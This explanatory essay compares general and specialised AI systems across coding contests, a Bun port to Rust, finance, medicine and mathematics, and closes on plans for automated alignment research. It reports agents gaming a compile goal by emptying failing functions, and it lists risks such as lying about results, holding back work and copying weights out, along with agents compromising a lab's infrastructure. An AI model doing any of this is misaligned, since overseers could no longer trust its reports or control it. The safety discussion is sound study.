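| Copy characters 5 to 7 | 706 | )-7 | 220 |
| Copy the text between the first and last hyphens | 706 | 706 | no output |
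| Copy the second number | 706 | 706 | 220 |

The second example rules out counting characters, and the third rules out the fixed text and the hyphens, which leaves "copy the second number".

There are far too many candidate programs to check one by one. If the output is "425-706-7709", there are 2,048 ways to cut its 12 characters into pieces. But there are only 78 possible pieces, so the synthesiser works out how to produce each piece once and reuses the result. It also describes the start and end of a copied piece separately. If there are 100 ways to describe each, it stores 200 descriptions, which together represent 10,000 programs. When the user adds a second example, the synthesiser keeps only what the stored descriptions for the two examples have in common.

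When no single rule fits every example, the synthesiser divides the examples into groups and looks for a test that tells the groups apart. One of Gulwani's tasks mixes telephone numbers that include an area code with others that don't. The resulting program checks whether the text contains three separate numbers. If so, it joins them with hyphens. Otherwise, it puts "425-" in front.

Several programs usually still fit the examples when the user stops giving them. The synthesiser prefers the simplest and highlights any cell where the remaining programs disagree, so that the user knows what to check. The programs can disagree harmlessly about text that isn't in the spreadsheet. This applies Vapnik's advice, since the user needs answers only for the rows in the sheet.

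It also means a program can be right for the wrong reason. A colleague of Gulwani's wanted to pick out the visitor counts for web pages in a folder called "pictures". The synthesised program did this correctly without checking for that word, because the addresses in that folder happened to be the only ones with six slashes. It could easily have failed on another list of pages.

On more than 100 tasks, mostly from the forums and Excel's developers, the synthesiser took less than a tenth of a second on average and never needed more than four rounds of examples. Gulwani found no task that the language could express but the synthesiser could not solve. The language could not express some tasks, such as turning a date into a day of the week, which requires knowledge of the calendar.

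Microsoft put the method into Excel 2013 as FlashFill, which Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the first mass-market product of its kind. The core algorithm took fewer than 5,000 lines of code, and more than 500 million people were using spreadsheets, so the break-even number was far smaller than the number of likely uses. FlashFill is specialised compared with programming in general, but it is a very good general solver within its own family of problems.

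### OpenAI's contest system and the general model that beat it

Language models can write programs in ordinary programming languages from English descriptions. Programming contests are a convenient test of this ability because the problems are new and described in prose, and hidden tests determine the score. One of the first strong systems, DeepMind's AlphaCode, generated up to a million programs for each problem, then used a human-designed procedure to choose ten to submit.

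OpenAI used a similar design for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students, and later compared it with a more general model. The comparison, reported in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), is the closest thing to a direct test of a specialised system against a general one, because OpenAI built both systems and tested them on the same six problems. The problems are worth 600 points in total, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs for each.

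The specialised system, o1-ioi, started from o1, a general model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. The team gave it further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, and then built a procedure for choosing what to submit:

1. Split each problem into its subtasks, which the IOI scores separately.
2. Generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
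3. Have the model write test inputs, and group together programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
4. Rank the groups using a learned score and penalties for failed tests, with weights tuned on problems from earlier years.
5. Submit up to 50 programs, starting with the hardest subtask and moving on from any that is solved.

Competing live, o1-ioi scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. Choosing 50 programs at random for each problem would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. It had therefore written many correct programs that the selection procedure failed to pick.

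OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next general reasoning model. The team gave o3 each problem whole, generated 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 on which the model had done the most computation. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 had also learned for itself a version of the testing strategy that the o1-ioi team had built by hand. It often wrote a slow, simple program as well as a fast one and checked that their outputs agreed.

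Ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, show how much each addition was worth.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on programming | 1807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the published tests | 2092 |
| The same, with the full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, and more than half of that came from the simplest step, rejecting programs that failed the tests given with the problem. The next general model scored 510 points higher than the specialised o1 without any of this work, which fits Sutton's bitter lesson.

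But o3 and o1-ioi differ in more than specialisation. OpenAI trained o3 later and with much more computation, and the version of o3 that took the IOI test was newer than the one with the Codeforces rating and had seen more recent data. A fair test of specialisation would give o3 the same extra training and selection procedure as o1-ioi, or give o1 as much general training as o3 had. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* does neither. It shows that waiting for the next general model would have been a better plan than building o1-ioi, but not whether a specialised o3 would have been better still.

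### General models at the 2025 contests

OpenAI entered the 2025 IOI with several general reasoning models, none trained specially for the contest. One had just reached gold-medal standard in a mathematics contest. OpenAI used another model and a simple rule to choose the submissions. The system ranked sixth against 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). OpenAI researcher Noam Brown suggested that within a year the model alone might do better than any selection procedure the team could build around it.

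The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, followed in September. OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said that "we did not train any model specifically for the ICPC" (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-5, which was publicly available, solved 11 of the problems. An experimental model solved the last one and chose which programs to submit. An advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10.

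These results make it unlikely that o3's success was limited to one set of problems, but they do not show that a model can do this well without practice at programming. OpenAI's reasoning models learn partly by writing and running code, so even without preparation for a particular contest, a model may have practised on thousands of similar problems.

### NVIDIA's specialised system at IOI 2026

A year later, a specialised system from NVIDIA beat every human contestant at the IOI. It worked on the 2026 problems while the contest was under way, with the same limits on time, submissions and internet access, and scored 535.4 to the best human's 498.27. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes how NVIDIA built the system. The paper's earlier experiments on the 2025 problems measure the effects of training and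 repeated refinement separately, which OpenAI's comparison could not do.

They began with two of NVIDIA's general models, one with 30 billion weights and one with 550 billion. They trained both to imitate solutions, and the reasoning behind them, that a stronger general model had written for 22,000 contest problems. They then trained the smaller model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding each program that passed every test.

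The refinement procedure, GenCorrect, runs for five rounds. In each round the model writes up to 200 programs, and GenCorrect picks ten that differ as much as possible and submits them. The contest's judging system returns a score for each subtask. In the next round the model receives those scores and three of the earlier programs, and tries to improve on those programs.

| Average score on the IOI 2025 problems | Small model | Large model |
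|---|---|---|
| General model, one attempt | 130 | 273 |
| After specialised training, one attempt | 291 | 304 |
| After one round of GenCorrect | 361 | 344 |
| After five rounds | 468 | 502 |

A gold medal required 438 points. Specialised training added 161 points to the small model's score but only 31 to that of the large model, which was much better to begin with. Repeated refinement added 177 points for the small model and 198 for the large one, about six times what training added for the large model.

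Much of that gain comes from having more attempts. If the rules had allowed 200 independent submissions per problem, the large model would have scored 505, about the same as it did with GenCorrect and 50 submissions. GenCorrect mainly provides the benefit of many attempts within the submission limit, and it depends on informative scores. In the ICPC, where the judges report only whether a program passed, five rounds raised the large model's average from 9.0 problems to 9.6.

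For the 2026 contest, the team also retrained the large model on solutions from a better teacher, made it faster but somewhat less accurate, and generated 1,000 programs in the last round instead of 200, using up to 760 GPUs. These changes may have made little difference. In five later runs on the same problems, the standard version of GenCorrect averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so the live score is within the range that luck could explain.

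The result is weaker evidence for specialised models than it first appears. Even the standard runs used a model trained specially for contests, but that model was trained on solutions from general models and still scored below them. GLM-5.2, the general model that supplied the training solutions for the live system, averaged 66.0% of the available points on the 2025 problems in a single attempt, while the model trained on its solutions averaged 59.4%. Ficek and colleagues report the effects of refinement only for their own specialised models, and GLM-5.2 might have done as well or better with the same procedure and hardware.

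Specialisation had a clearer advantage in cost. After its training, the small model did better in one attempt than the large general model, while using about an eighteenth as many weights at a time. Someone who needs to solve many contest problems cheaply has a good reason to train a small model for them. Brown's prediction has not come true for NVIDIA's models, which still gained more from the procedure around them than from anything else in the table.

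### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Unlike contest programs, which are short and don't have to be maintained, Bun is a large program with more than 22 million downloads a month. It is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

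Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the result up as a guide. After a trial on three files, about 64 agents translated all 1,448 files. For every agent that wrote code, two others checked the code for faults and a fourth made the corrections. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked through the failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six platforms.

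The test suite made this possible. Bun's developers had written it in TypeScript, a language based on JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version exactly as it had tested the Zig one. On Linux it makes nearly 1.4 million checks. The agents could translate the old program and use the tests to find mistakes, so they did not have to work out from a description what Bun should do. The agents that wrote a C compiler earlier in the year had similarly relied on existing tests and an existing compiler.

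The agents still found shortcuts. When Sumner told them to make the code compile, some replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, which is a form of reward hacking. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says the problem stopped within a few hours. Before merging the code, Sumner checked that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.

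At list prices the computation cost about $165,000. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the port by hand. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely notes that $165,000 is about one engineer's annual salary at a mid-tier American company, so the port cost about a third as much as it would have by hand, not counting Sumner's own time. Gergely thinks other teams could repeat the method if they have a very thorough test suite, an engineer who knows the program well, and the money to try. Gergely also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who finds Fable best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions".

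Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, doubts that the tests were good enough. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code should be trusted to check a million new lines. The port introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed. One came from an instruction that the Zig code ran inside a safety check. Rust removes that kind of check from release builds, which removed the instruction too. The code looked almost the same in both languages, and the fault did not appear in the build developers use for testing.

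Kelley is right that passing the tests could not prove the new code correct, but the tests only had to show where the new version behaved differently from the old one, which is easier than finding every bug in Bun. The agents had also compared the two versions file by file, and the Rust compiler rules out some kinds of error that the tests might miss. Claude Code has run on the new version since June 2026, and Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust code in his own copy. A stable public release followed in August.

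Bun's developers had built the test suite over several years for their own use, so the $165,000 doesn't include its cost. A team writing an entirely new program would have to write the tests too, and would have no old version to compare the program with.

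## Large pretrained models compared with specialised systems

The agents that ported Bun run on a *pretrained model*, a model trained on broad data and then applied to many tasks. The same kind of model now answers medical questions, reads company accounts and proves theorems. In the mid-2010s, a developer would have built a separate system for each of these jobs.

### One objective for every kind of text

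A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, training adjusts its weights to reduce the average penalty over T tokens:

−(log p₁ + log p₂ + ... + log p_T) / T.

With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is 1 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 10 if the probability was about one in a thousand.

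Training a language model to predict the next token requires no hand labelling, because the text supplies the right answer at every position. BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, learned from 569 billion such predictions. Labels for a single task take far more work per example. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) explain in *BloombergGPT* that, to test whether models could tell good news for a company from bad, Bloomberg had to settle the rules for labelling, have two people label each example and bring in a third to break ties. Building a separate system for every task requires labels like these for each one.

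Many tasks can be turned into next-token prediction. To classify a sentence from financial news, Wu and colleagues gave the model the sentence followed by a question about its sentiment, and compared the probabilities of "positive", "negative" and "neutral" as the next word. A few solved examples at the start of the prompt were enough to specify the task, and the model's weights did not change.

The tasks also have a lot in common. Grammar helps with predicting almost any text, and arithmetic helps with both company accounts and physics homework. In Baxter's terms, grammar and arithmetic are shared parameters that examples from every task help to set. TabPFN needed invented training tables, but language models could train on trillions of words that people had already written for other reasons.

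Pretraining can be simple to set up but expensive to run. Training BloombergGPT took about 53 days on 512 chips, or 650,000 chip-hours, and *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost at $2.67 million. Predicting text is also only a proxy for what users want. A model that does it well will reproduce common mistakes, so developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give correct answers.

### Does pretraining break Vapnik's principle?

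Vapnik advised against solving a more general problem as an intermediate step when information is limited. Modelling all kinds of text in order to classify a few headlines seems to go against this advice. Although language-model developers have plenty of information, someone with 200 labelled headlines still has very little about headlines. But the general problem comes with a huge supply of data that a headline classifier could not use directly. Vapnik compared two uses of the same data, whereas pretraining adds more. Pretraining therefore falls outside the principle's condition and does not show that the principle is wrong.

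Bloomberg used general text to make up for a shortage of financial data when it trained its specialised model. The company had collected financial documents for 40 years, but its dataset came to only 363 billion tokens, and just 5 billion of those were Bloomberg's own writing. Under standard scaling rules, a model trained on its computing budget should have used about 1.1 trillion tokens. Wu and colleagues call themselves "data limited" and explain that they added 345 billion tokens of general text, which made up almost half of the training data.

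### BloombergGPT and GPT-4 on finance tasks

Financial language can mislead a general model. A headline about a company cutting 10,000 jobs would usually be bad news, but it may raise the share price. Bloomberg expected training on financial text to help, and its model did outperform general models of similar size. BloombergGPT, with 50 billion weights, averaged 62.5 out of 100 on five public finance tests, compared with 53.0 for OPT, a general model with 66 billion. On Bloomberg's internal sentiment tests, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 and OPT 35.8.

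OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Bloomberg published these results. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-4 on the five public tests and compared its scores with BloombergGPT's published scores and those of the best small models trained for each task.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
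|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about company reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |
| Sentiment of news sentences | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular subject | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |

GPT-4 beat the finance model on four of five tasks without special training in finance. However, the comparison is not closely matched. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, which Li and colleagues suspect explains much of the difference. The two teams may not have used identical test sentences, and Li and colleagues could not test GPT-4 on the internal tasks for which Bloomberg built its model.

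The small models did best on the last two tasks. The one that found names was a conditional random field, a statistical method with no pretraining. It scored 83 after learning from similar agreements, but only 17 after learning from ordinary news. This is the kind of case Vapnik had in mind, and it also shows how badly such a method can transfer. The headline classifier, by contrast, started from BERT, a model that Google had pretrained on general text, and only its last stage of training was specialised.

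### Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4 on medical exams

Google built Med-PaLM 2 by training its general model PaLM 2 further on medical questions and adding an elaborate prompting procedure. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal et al., 2023) reports that Med-PaLM 2 scored up to 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples in its prompt.

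A team at Microsoft then raised GPT-4's score without changing its weights. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, call their procedure Medprompt:

1. GPT-4 works through a training set of questions, and the system saves its reasoning wherever it reaches the right answer.
2. For each new question, the system finds the five most similar training questions and adds them to the prompt, with the saved reasoning.
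3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 90.2%, making 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2. The team set aside a fifth of the questions in each medical dataset until the design was final. The average score on those questions was slightly higher than on the rest, so the team had probably not tuned the procedure to the test. Medprompt helped about as much on exams in subjects such as law and accounting.

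GPT-4 with a plain prompt was behind Med-PaLM 2, so the prompting made the difference. Medprompt also relied on medical data, a stock of questions with known answers, but using it this way cost much less than retraining. Medprompt called the model five times per question, while Med-PaLM 2 could take 44 calls. Nori and colleagues did not try Medprompt on Med-PaLM 2, and they think further training and better prompting might work well together.

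### General and tuned models in 2026

Most newer studies compare a tuned model with a general one that is also larger or more recent. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that medical models mostly did no better than general ones, but warns that such differences make it impossible to conclude that medical tuning doesn't work. The same problem affects *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (August 2026), in which two finance-tuned models were much worse at finding errors in financial documents than Qwen3-8B, a general model of about the same size. Both tuned models were built on an older generation of Qwen, so the gap partly reflects progress in general models.

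Tests that compare a tuned model with its base model are more informative, but their results conflict. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, ran 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks and found that medical tuning improved most scores and lowered few. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a medical version of Llama 3.1 understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it. In *MedMeta* (2026), models wrote the conclusions of reviews that combine many medical studies. Google's medical model MedGemma did better than the general Gemma when both relied on memory, but the two did not differ significantly when they could read the studies. Tuning may therefore mostly add knowledge that a search tool can also supply.

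The strongest general models still outperform specialised models on most medical tests. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji et al., 2026) collected 2,756 real cases from online medical communities and scored answers against points that physicians had made. GPT-5.2 led with 39.2%, while the best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%. But Baichuan M3 beat another large general model, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.3%. An OpenAI model did the scoring, which may have helped OpenAI's models a little.

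One study of a finished product had the opposite result. OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering tool, receives more than a million questions a day from US physicians. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare its answers with those of three general models, without knowing which system had written each answer. For each system, the table shows how often physicians preferred its answer for accuracy, minus how often they preferred the other answer.

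| System | Wins minus losses, percentage points |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, which only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed. Its lead shrank to 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench, a public test. Feng and colleagues also discuss an earlier study in which general tools did better than OpenEvidence on several measures. That study took its questions from a ChatGPT system, so each kind of tool did better on questions people had originally asked that kind of tool. The general models could search the web but had little medical prompting, so OpenEvidence's lead shows the value of customising a product, which can be done without training a specialised model.

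### Mathematics: from AlphaProof to Navier–Stokes

Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems into Lean, and trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning to prove or disprove them. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model, which suggested extra points and lines to draw, with a program that worked out the consequences by fixed rules. It solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof took up to three days on some of the other problems, while human contestants have nine hours in total. People also had to translate the contest problems into Lean for AlphaProof.

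At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, general models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems and reached the gold-medal score of 35. They read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and kept to the contestants' time limit, though Google had given its model extra training in mathematical reasoning, including a collection of good solutions. The problems differed from the previous year's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the general models had clearly caught up with the specialised systems within a year, much as o3 had overtaken o1-ioi in programming. Specialised systems also improved. Harmonic's reached a gold-medal score that year with proofs checked in Lean, while the general models' proofs needed human graders.

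General models have since learned to write Lean as well. In September 2026 OpenAI used one to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could break down, its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The new proof shows that it can, in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force.

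OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how this happened. The company gave different versions of the problem to different groups of AI agents, asking some to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem about fluids with no viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other famous problems, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI turned to the version with an outside force after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its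 agents saw that work.

This case shows a general solver succeeding on a single, extremely hard instance, though people decided where to direct the effort. It can't tell us which approach is better, because no specialised system worked on the problem with comparable resources. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would cost $1.3 million at an illustrative price of $10 per million. That is very little compared with the cost of developing the model, and the effort made sense because OpenAI had already built the model for other reasons.

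### Chess and proteins

Stockfish, a free chess program, plays far better than any person and runs on a laptop. It searches millions of positions a second and evaluates them with a small neural network trained only on chess. In a 2025 tournament between general language models, one model lost all its games because it kept attempting illegal moves. Models have improved since then, but an agent that needs a strong chess move can run Stockfish. Pretraining on text adds little in chess because the rules are exact, practice games are unlimited, and knowledge of other subjects hardly helps.

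Predicting the shape of a protein is also a poor fit for a model trained on text. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. Its design builds in geometry, and it compares related proteins from different species, because parts of a protein that change together in evolution often touch. General models use AlphaFold or a similar program as a tool to get a structure.

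General models have made more progress in designing new proteins. OpenAI had earlier trained a specialised model, GPT-4b micro, on protein sequences and information about their evolution and function, according to its *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests across five targets, there was evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound as intended. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026).

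Specialised models still helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so GPT-6.2 did not replace them. DeepMind's specialised AlphaProteo had success rates between 9% and 88% in 2024, depending on the target. Some targets are much harder than others, so these figures can't show which system is better, but they give no sign that the general model is ahead.

### Small tuned models and the cost of each query

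A small model can be the better choice even if a large one is more accurate. The smallest version of MedGemma, with 4 billion weights, cost about 500 times less to run than the most expensive model compared in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the 27-billion-weight version did better than two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, on 3,076 medical questions. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, and was particularly good at telling specific disorders apart. At planning a patient's care, it scored 81.7%, well below the best general models, which scored about 96%.

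A tiny model may be enough for a narrow enough task. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with 0.1 billion parameters that sorted patients' requests better than two 7-billion-parameter models, one general and one medical. The comparison is uneven because only the small model had trained on the hospital's own records. But a hospital with such records can usually train a small model on them.

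The usual break-even calculation is reversed here, because the general model already exists and the specialised one is the investment that repeated use has to repay. Suppose a general model costs one cent per query, a tuned model costs 1/500 as much, and building the tuned model costs $50,000. If both are accurate enough, the tuned model breaks even after about 5 million queries. A service with a million queries a day would reach that point in five days, while a clinic with a thousand queries a month would take more than 400 years. If the price of the general model halves, the break-even point doubles to about 10 million queries.

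### Better to use, or cheaper to build?

GPT-4 outperforms BloombergGPT, but that does not show which would have been cheaper to build from scratch. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, while *FinGPT* estimates that BloombergGPT cost $2.67 million. For $100 million, OpenAI could have trained about 37 specialised models at that price, so GPT-4 would have been a very expensive way to get a model for finance alone.

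On these figures, the general model breaks even at 38 fields, and people use GPT-4 and its successors in far more than that. The true number may be lower, because BloombergGPT was not as good as GPT-4 at most of the tasks, and a finance model that matched it would have cost more. It might not have been possible at all, given how little financial text there is. (Both figures are rough, and they may not cover the same expenses.)

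Biologists who wanted to know the shapes of proteins in 2018 had no reason to wait for a general AI, because a specialised system turned out to work better and take much less compute to train. AlphaFold 2's final training run took about 11 days on 128 of Google's TPU cores, or about 34,000 core-hours. That is roughly a twentieth of the chip-hours used to train BloombergGPT, although the chips were different and neither figure includes earlier experiments.

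Many specialised systems, including Med-PaLM 2, MedGemma and the BERT headline classifier, began as general models. Their low costs depend on someone else having paid for pretraining. A hospital choosing between a general model and a tuned one can ignore that expense, because it pays only for tuning and use. But anyone who needs an ability that no existing model has must include the cost of creating it, and GPT-4's success at finance is not evidence that training a general model would be the cheaper way to create that ability.

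## The case for having a general AI researcher solve alignment

Nobody yet knows how to align a *superintelligence*, an AI system much smarter than any person. People could try to work it out themselves, or they could build an AI that is about as good at alignment research as they are, make sure they can trust it, and have it do the remaining research. An AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments is called an *automated alignment researcher*.

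The plan relies on a general solver, since an AI that can do research could do it on many subjects. But this solver doesn't have to be smarter than people, so its builders hope that aligning it will be easier than the alignment problem they want it to solve.

### From a 2022 proposal to a 2028 target

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, set out the idea in March 2022 in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. A minimal viable product is the simplest version that is good enough to use, which in this case is an AI just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. Leike thought humans might be able to build such an AI even if a complete solution to alignment was beyond them. Alignment research was also short of people, and a company with this AI could get more research done by buying computing power.

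OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) made the idea one of three parts of the company's strategy. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) then announced a team led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team was to build the researcher and use it to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. According to *What is superalignment?*, OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, so the team never showed whether the plan would work.

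Leike kept to the plan at Anthropic. His *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argues that a human-level automated alignment researcher is now close and will come from a series of small improvements to existing models. By then Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and could run standard experiments mostly by itself.

OpenAI now describes its goal more broadly. In October 2025 it said it wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). The 2028 system would run its own research projects (The Decoder, *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*).

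OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal on time. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had already told The Information that GPT-5.6 was preferable to a human intern for most tasks.

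OpenAI expects the 2028 system to work on alignment as well as on making AI more capable. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says the company believes it needs AIs to "iterate alongside us" to make enough progress on alignment. It also describes the 2028 goal more cautiously, as AI systems doing a significant fraction of the research together with people.

### Five premises

The argument for the plan has five premises:

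1. An AI about as good as human alignment researchers is easier to align than a superintelligence.
2. People can read its work and judge whether it is good.
3. If people could work out how to align a superintelligence, so could this AI.
4. Many copies of it can run at once, quickly and cheaply.
5. Each generation can help align the next, more capable one, until one of them can align a superintelligence.

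Carlsmith gives a logical argument for part of the first premise in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, so anyone who can build one can also build an automated alignment researcher. A weaker system that can do the job should be no harder to align, so automating alignment research may be possible even when aligning a superintelligence directly isn't.

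This shows only that the researcher is *no harder* to align. In Daniel Filan's *24* (2023), an episode of his podcast AXRP, Leike gave reasons to think it is much easier. People can give the system small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and combine the results, so it needs no long-term goals of its own. It also doesn't have to compete with other products, so its developers can trade some capability for safety. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires knowing the big picture. Leike replied that developers can put the big picture in the prompt and have people judge each suggestion straight away, instead of training the system on how a four-year project turns out. But OpenAI conceded in 2022 that even the least capable models able to help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned".

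The second premise assumes that recognising good research is easier than producing it. Leike adds that people should be able to follow a human-level alignment researcher's work because alignment is their own field. Where they can't judge the work unaided, a second model can write critiques that point out flaws.

Leike proposed a way to test such a critic. Someone plants a subtle flaw in a copy of a piece of work. The developers train one version of the model to tell the flawed copy from the original, ask another version to critique the flawed copy, and compare the results. If the model can pick out the flawed copy 90% of the time but mentions the flaw in only 50% of its critiques, it fails to report many problems that it can detect. If the two figures are close, people have some reason to trust the critiques. The test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer to the original problem,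 but it can't reveal flaws that the model can't detect.

The third premise doesn't claim that people could solve alignment. Carlsmith thinks that if no amount of human-level research would be enough, the remaining options are to never build superintelligence or to enhance human researchers. The premise does require the AI to match people at every kind of work in alignment research. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) notes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others, so a model could be far better than people at mathematics and still worse at choosing a research direction.

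In support of the fourth premise, Leike told Filan that "all you need to do is buy more GPUs". The gain depends heavily on how much of the work people still have to do. If human time is the only limit and AI takes over a fraction f of the work, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating 90% of the work multiplies output by 10, 99% by 100, and 99.9% by 1,000.

In late 2025 the gains at Anthropic were much smaller. In an informal poll, managers of its alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants. If they expected the smaller team with assistants to get as much done as the full team without them, the assistants were raising each person's output by at least 11–33%. The models have improved a lot since then.

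### The bootstrapping chain

The fifth premise describes *bootstrapping*, which means using each generation of AI to help align the next. In the plans of Leike and OpenAI, the process works roughly like this:

1. A company trains a general model that is capable enough to do alignment research. Leike expected others to take care of this step, because so many people were already working on it.
2. The alignment team trains the model to do this research honestly and well, with AI critics to help judge the difficult parts.
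3. The team checks the model with methods it did not use in training, such as searching the model's internals for signs of deception. It also trains some misaligned models on purpose, to confirm that its checks would catch them.
4. Many copies of the model go to work on aligning its successor. They don't start on superintelligence, which may need very different methods.
5. The team applies what they find to the successor, checks that model too, and gives it the research to continue.
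6. After enough rounds, a system is able to do the research that superintelligence requires. Leike hopes this might include mathematical guarantees but says nobody knows what it would look like.

The first agent has to be able to do good research and has to be trying to do it. It must not lie about its results, hold back its best work, recommend methods that would secretly give it or a related system more power, or copy its own weights out of the company's control. Leike suggested measuring how good a model is at deception and at copying out its weights, and comparing that with how useful it is for research. The agent can have other faults. For example, it can often be wrong, as long as people can find the good ideas among the bad ones.

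There is some evidence that developers can produce such an agent. In Anthropic's automated audits, one AI tries to provoke the model being tested into misbehaving, and another judges the result. Leike reports that Anthropic's models did much better on these audits during 2025, and that fairly simple changes to training nearly eliminated one serious kind of misbehaviour. But in July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused some training for two weeks. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

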